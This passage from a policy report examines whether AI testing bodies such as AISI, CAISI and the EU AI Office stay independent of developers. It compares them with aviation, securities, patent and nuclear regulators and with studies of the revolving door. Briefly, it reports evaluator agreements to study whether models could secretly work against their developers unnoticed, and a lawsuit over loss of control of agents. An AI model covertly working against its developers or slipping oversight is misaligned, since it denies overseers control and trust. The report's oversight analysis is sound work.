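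These reports count against the idea that AISI simply defers to the companies. They don't rule out a subtler influence, because AISI can only report on models that it receives. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can withhold the model, which leaves the public without a report. Outside testers had good reason to examine Mythos 5.1 because it had relaxed safeguards. AISI's private findings might also be harsher or gentler than its published ones. CAISI's independence is even harder to judge from its output, because the White House stopped it from publishing model assessments in June.

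### What legal powers add

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models on the European market. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reported that Lucilla Sioli, who heads the office, reminded MEPs of these upcoming powers in May, during a debate on Mythos that Anthropic declined to join. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Regnier said the Commission would use the powers to make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

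In its first formal requests, in late August, the EU AI Office asked for information, such as missing summaries of training data, but not for models. Unlike AISI, it can fine a company that refuses to answer. A public summary of training data has far too little detail for a tester to find out whether a model was trained on tasks like those in the test. The office would have to ask for internal documents to get that detail.

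The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). These talks probably resemble AISI's dealings with companies, except that companies know the AI Office can fine them. The office is also small, which gives it good reason to avoid legal disputes when talks are enough.

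It is unclear whether the new powers helped the EU get Mythos 5. ENISA's access became public less than six weeks after the powers took effect, but Anthropic had made its offer in May, and the American government had since eased its restrictions. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1.

A legal power to demand access also has limits. The Commission's most serious threat is to restrict a model in Europe, which matters less to a company that offers the model only to selected partners, most of them American. And if the US government forbade a company to send a model abroad, the company could not obey both that order and a European demand for the model. A legal right of access would have helped AISI if Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by choice, but perhaps not if the company was following the US government's wishes.

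AISI is not asking for such a right. On 12 October, the day Narayan announced that it would regain access, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper says AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers but wants to help them agree on good practice, which might later inform formal standards. This approach probably helps AISI keep the companies' goodwill, and the researchers it hires may prefer it too. But the next time a company refuses access, AISI will be able to do little more than try to persuade it. NDTV Profit reported that some British politicians have pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for stricter rules on American developers.

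### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this for AI companies in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could observe a model during its development, whereas AISI usually sees it near the end. AISI wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

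In November, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire became the first four organisations to sign agreements with OpenAI. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, ITPro reported. It will have access to some unreleased models, training data and records of earlier suspicious behaviour. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

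These private organisations may therefore learn things that AISI does not. An evaluator with the training data could check whether a model had already been trained on the test, and one who follows a training run could see when an unwanted behaviour appeared.

A company that invites evaluators in can also limit what they see or send them away. OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. In a disagreement over those needs, OpenAI would probably prevail because it owns the systems. Evaluators who want to be invited back may also soften their criticism, as an official might with a possible future employer. METR is one of the European Commission's contractors. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model as an independent expert, it would first have to decide whether the OpenAI agreement compromised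 METR's independence.

OpenAI does face pressure to keep its promise. It agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. California is suing it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control over its agents. Dismissing an evaluator now would attract attention, at least if the evaluator were free to talk about it. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI became news within about a week, but the publicity alone did not get AISI the model. When the White House later held back other models, a British minister lobbied to restore AISI's access. A private evaluator that loses its place inside a company may have nobody in government to lobby for it.

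## Aviation, finance and patents: what happened when other regulators relied on industry

The three AI bodies are too new for anyone to measure whether relying on industry has biased them, but there is better evidence on older regulators. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do part of its checking, and it approved an aircraft with a fatal flaw. Economists have also tracked officials who left regulators for private jobs, to find out whether they had been lenient with the firms that later hired them.

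### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it does not check every part of the design itself. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to confirm on its behalf that particular systems meet its requirements. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and they answer to Boeing managers.

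The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors of this type, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

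The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes four occasions on which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a result he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

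In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the combination that later brought down both aircraft. He did not pass these concerns on to the FAA. Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that did not work, and did not tell the FAA either.

Some of this silence broke no rule. Boeing, for example, had no duty to give the FAA the simulator result. The representatives also had reasons to be cautious. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

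The FAA made mistakes of its own. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. On other questions, including lightning protection on the Boeing 787, FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

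In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The evidence for the individual incidents is strong because it comes largely from Boeing's emails and minutes. But capture is a broader judgement about why officials behaved as they did, and poor communication between FAA offices explains some of the same failures.

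### Delegating work and hiring from industry

The 737 MAX is a poor guide to what happens when a regulator hires people from industry, because the authorised representatives still worked for Boeing, which decided their pay and promotion while they judged its aircraft. A former OpenAI researcher at AISI may feel loyal to old colleagues or hope to return, but OpenAI cannot cut that person's salary for an unwelcome finding.

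A closer parallel in AI would be a government that accepts a developer's own safety tests, or relies on evaluators whom the developer pays. The AI Office partly accepts developers' own tests when it works from documents that companies supply. Company employees choose what to include in those documents, much as Boeing's representatives chose which concerns to pass on.

People did move between the FAA and the industry. Ali Bahrami, who led aviation safety at the FAA when the second 737 MAX crashed, had once left the agency for the manufacturers' trade association, but he returned in 2017, after the FAA had certified the aircraft. Former FAA officials also seem to be rare at the top of large companies. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that 495 of 6,430 directors and executive officers at S&P 500 companies had worked in government, but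 few or none at the FAA. The count would not include an FAA engineer who took a job below executive level at Boeing.

FAA managers also overruled specialists who had recognised some dangers. Hiring more specialists would not have solved that problem. CAISI has a similar weakness, since its scientists could not prevent officials from halting publication of their work.

### What the 2020 law changed

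In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the conditions. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and assign its own staff to advise them. The agency may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties if managers interfere with the employees who act for the FAA.

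Congress also tightened the rules on FAA staff who leave for industry. Inspectors already had to wait two years after leaving before they could represent an airline they had overseen in its dealings with the FAA. The law extended this restriction to staff who certify aircraft.

The reform reduced the pressure on Boeing's representatives but did not remove it. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing had reorganised how the representatives were managed, leaving fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay or by ranking a representative lower when choosing whom to lay off. Some of that risk is hard to avoid while Boeing employs the representatives.

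Congress later weakened one part of the law. The FAA had let Boeing leave a modern crew-alerting system out of the 737 MAX, partly because of the cost, and the law required such a system on any new aircraft certified after December 2022. Two more versions of the 737 MAX were still awaiting approval. As the deadline arrived, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements, so the concession came from elected politicians rather than from officials hoping for jobs at Boeing.

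### Two theories about the next job

An official who hopes to work in industry could go easy on potential employers to please them, which researchers call "quid pro quo" or "rent seeking". Or, according to the "human capital" theory, the official could work harder and enforce the rules more strictly to show potential employers how capable he or she is.

Which of these happens should depend on what the employer wants. A firm will look for an official who has applied the rules well if it needs someone who understands complicated rules, but it will care more about friendly relations if it wants influence over the official's former colleagues.

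Zheng, in *The revolving door*, proposes another theory, "market expansion", in which officials gain by increasing demand for their own expertise. Stricter or more complicated rules make companies more willing to pay people who understand them. An official with this motive might look tough while imposing rules that do little for the public.

These theories are difficult to test by comparing officials who leave with those who stay, because talented people may enforce the law better and also receive more job offers, even if the offers do not affect how they work. Researchers therefore look for more specific patterns, such as whether officials treat one company differently from others.

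### Securities lawyers

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of financial markets. They followed 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, which may defend companies against the SEC. Another 58% were still at the SEC when the data ended.

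The researchers measured the damages the SEC collected, whether a case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. A lawyer worried about future jobs might prefer not to charge a chief executive, because doing so antagonises an influential person. Counting victories would have been of little use because 93% of the cases ended in settlements.

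In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined private firms collected more than those who did not. The two groups did not differ in how often their cases led to criminal proceedings or included charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC cases. The researchers ranked law firms by how often they defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm three-quarters of the way up that ranking had collected 28% more in damages than those who joined one in the middle. Their cases were 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

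This supports the human capital theory, since the firms with the most use for knowledge of the SEC hired its tougher lawyers. Ability could still explain part of the result. The researchers controlled for legal education and experience, and argued that if ability were the whole explanation, talented lawyers who joined other kinds of firm should also have been tougher, but they were not.

Some results were weaker, however, when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. In these situations, personal connections might matter more than legal skill.

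A bigger limitation is that the study only examines what happens after the SEC files a case. It could not detect a lawyer who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation, because the SEC does not publish the cases it decides not to bring. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court.

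### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018; working paper, revised 2024) examined more than a million patent applications. Examiners decide whether to grant each one, and some later join the law firms that file applications for inventors, where the pay is much higher.

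The office assigns applications within each technical team almost at random, so examiners cannot easily pick strong applications from firms they like. This let the researchers compare how the same examiner treated different firms. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

An examiner might have favoured a future employer because they liked the firm and its work, so the researchers looked for other signs that job prospects were responsible. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal area, where they might have worked instead. They favoured firms near their old universities too, and people often look for jobs in places they know. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

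The job market also mattered. Examiners' grant rates were 7.4 percentage points higher for their future employers than for other firms in years of weak private-sector job growth, and 16 points higher in years of strong growth. Examiners' personal preferences among law firms are unlikely to explain this difference, because such preferences are unlikely to follow the business cycle so closely.

The extra patents were also worse by a common measure of quality, since other inventors' patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Examiners also demanded fewer changes from future employers. Examination usually adds about 65 words to a patent's broadest claim, which narrows what the patent covers. When the firm later hired the examiner, examination added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words.

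Tabakovic and Wollmann think this can happen without secret deals between examiners and law firms. A patent examiner may avoid annoying someone who could soon offer them a job. Senior examiners must review junior colleagues' decisions, but they are busy and often approve them with little scrutiny.

The patent and SEC results could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The SEC study mainly tested whether lawyers who left were tougher overall, while the patent study tested whether examiners favoured particular firms. Patents granted by examiners who later left were cited 6% to 9% more often overall than those granted by their colleagues. An official can therefore be better than average at the job and still favour a future employer.

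AISI could find flaws in every developer's models and still treat one developer more gently. Someone would have to compare how the same testers treated different companies to detect this.

### Banks and government contractors

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what financial firms gain when they hire former regulators, using data on executives from 2001 to 2015. The number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24% over that period. A firm's shares rose by 0.6% on average, relative to its industry, on the day it announced such a hire.

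The rise in share prices fits either theory, because investors would value both expertise and influence. The changes in risk are more informative. In the quarter after the hire, the firms became less risky and did more to manage their risks, especially if the new executive came from an agency that monitored financial risk directly. If the firms had hired these people as a reward for leniency, there would be no obvious reason for risk to fall. But the fall in risk does not prove that the officials had been strict with the firms beforehand.

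A study of banking regulators by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013) also found little sign that officials traded leniency for industry jobs. More people moved into regulatory jobs when enforcement was more intense, the opposite of what the researchers would expect from such a trade. The study found that regulators lost more staff to the private sector during booms and had some difficulty keeping their most skilled people. The AI bodies are trying to recruit and keep researchers during a similar boom.

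The broadest recent study, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), is less reassuring. It covers the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. About half of the firms had at least one person in this group who had worked for one of 187 federal agencies.

The researchers then compared firms' government contracts before and after the firms hired a former official. After hiring someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, a firm was 74% to 87% more likely to win a contract from that agency in a given year than it had been three or more years before the hire. If officials had been awarding contracts in return for jobs, the increase should have appeared before they left. A 75% increase did appear in the year before the move, but the researchers could not link it to the officials with the most power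 over decisions. The firm might also have hired the person to help carry out a contract it had already won. Emery and Faccio therefore think knowledge is the main explanation.

That knowledge cost the public money. After hiring former officials, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, which should need less renegotiation, so unexpected technical problems don't convincingly explain it. Former officials can help a new employer at the public's expense even if they did honest work in government.

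The contract advantage did not appear when the official had left government more than two years before joining the firm. This lends some support to waiting periods, although the evidence is about government purchasing, not safety testing.

Other studies have mixed findings. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who moved through the revolving door enforced rules more strictly than colleagues who did not. But in earlier work that Emery and Faccio review, federal employees who later went to the private sector issued fewer regulations, and the ones they issued were cheaper to comply with. State insurance commissioners were more lenient before moving to private employers, and laws restricting such moves led to stricter oversight. The revolving door has no single effect that researchers can apply to AI.

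### Officials who came from industry

Most of these studies examine people leaving government. There is less evidence about people joining from industry, though critics of AISI and CAISI often worry about hires from AI companies.

In a smaller part of their SEC study, covering 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference in toughness between lawyers who had previously worked at private law firms and those who had not. This is mildly encouraging for governments that recruit from industry. But a law firm defends many clients, so joining the SEC from one is somewhat different from joining a testing body from a company whose products that body tests.

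The US communications regulator is a closer comparison, and two studies of it reached different conclusions. According to Emery and Faccio, Gormley found in 1979 that recruiting from the broadcasting industry was associated with more decisions in the industry's favour. Cohen extended the work in 1986 and found that commissioners' industry backgrounds did little to explain their votes. Commissioners make policy, so even Gormley's finding may not apply to scientists who run tests.

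### Inspectors at the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns how companies operate without depending on their employees. Since the late 1970s it has stationed its own resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations, normally at least two at each site. The inspectors have offices there and can enter almost any part of the plant without warning. They watch control-room staff, check repairs and read the operator's reports of problems.

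Many inspectors arrive with experience in the navy's nuclear programme or at power companies, but the NRC also puts new inspectors through its own qualification programme, which can take up to two years and ends with an oral examination. They take courses at a training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and practise in simulated control rooms.

The NRC pays inspectors on federal grades similar to CAISI's. Power companies may pay more, but they do not offer the seven-figure packages common at leading AI companies. The NRC has traditionally moved inspectors after no more than seven years at one site to prevent them from becoming too close to the people they supervise. It also forbids them to own shares in companies it regulates.

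Companies pay for most of this through legally required fees, so they cannot withdraw the money if they dislike an inspection. The fees therefore threaten independence less than voluntary industry funding for CAISI would.

Resident inspectors have not prevented every serious failure. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner layer to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had not recognised the signs. NRC staff had already suspected a related problem and wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to limit the operator's costs.

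The NRC's model would be hard to copy in AI. Reactors change slowly, so two years of training stays useful throughout a long career, while an AI tester would return from such a course to very different models. The NRC also has a legal right to put inspectors in plants, whereas the outside evaluators who recently began working inside OpenAI are there by agreement. AISI could more easily adopt the NRC's practice of rotating staff, by moving testers between developers' models every year or two, but doing so might cause a small team to lose knowledge it could not easily replace.

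### Where leniency would show in AI testing

AISI and CAISI do not grant patents, charge executives or certify products, so researchers cannot count lenient decisions in the same way. A tester who wanted to please a developer could give a model too little computing time, choose easier tasks or stop after finding a few minor flaws. Someone writing the report could soften it or delay it until after the model's release.

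Testing and reporting may also create different incentives. Developers pay for skill at finding flaws, so testers who want to work for a developer have a reason to be thorough, like the SEC lawyers whose toughness appealed to specialist law firms. But developers may place less value on public reports that embarrass them. Any leniency at AISI is therefore more likely to appear in what the institute publishes than in what its testers find.

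Patent examiners favoured future employers most when private firms were hiring, which is a concern because AI companies are recruiting heavily. But examiners made their decisions largely alone, while AISI's researchers work in teams. An AISI tester who wanted to hide a serious flaw might have to deceive or persuade several colleagues.

The AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, which gives researchers more to compare, such as how quickly it acts against different companies and how large the penalties are. But it regulates only a few frontier developers, and with a dozen cases even a large bias could look like chance. The patent study, by contrast, had more than a million applications.

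AISI could make bias easier to detect by recording who ran each test, where they had worked, how much time and computing they used, and what they found. If it assigned testers to models partly at random, as the patent office does with applications, an auditor could check whether former employees of a company treated its models differently. The auditor would also need the unpublished findings, because comparing them with the published reports is the most direct way to find out whether anyone had left something out. At CAISI, the auditor would also have to determine whether a finding was missing because a scientist was lenient or because of the administration's order to stop publishing.
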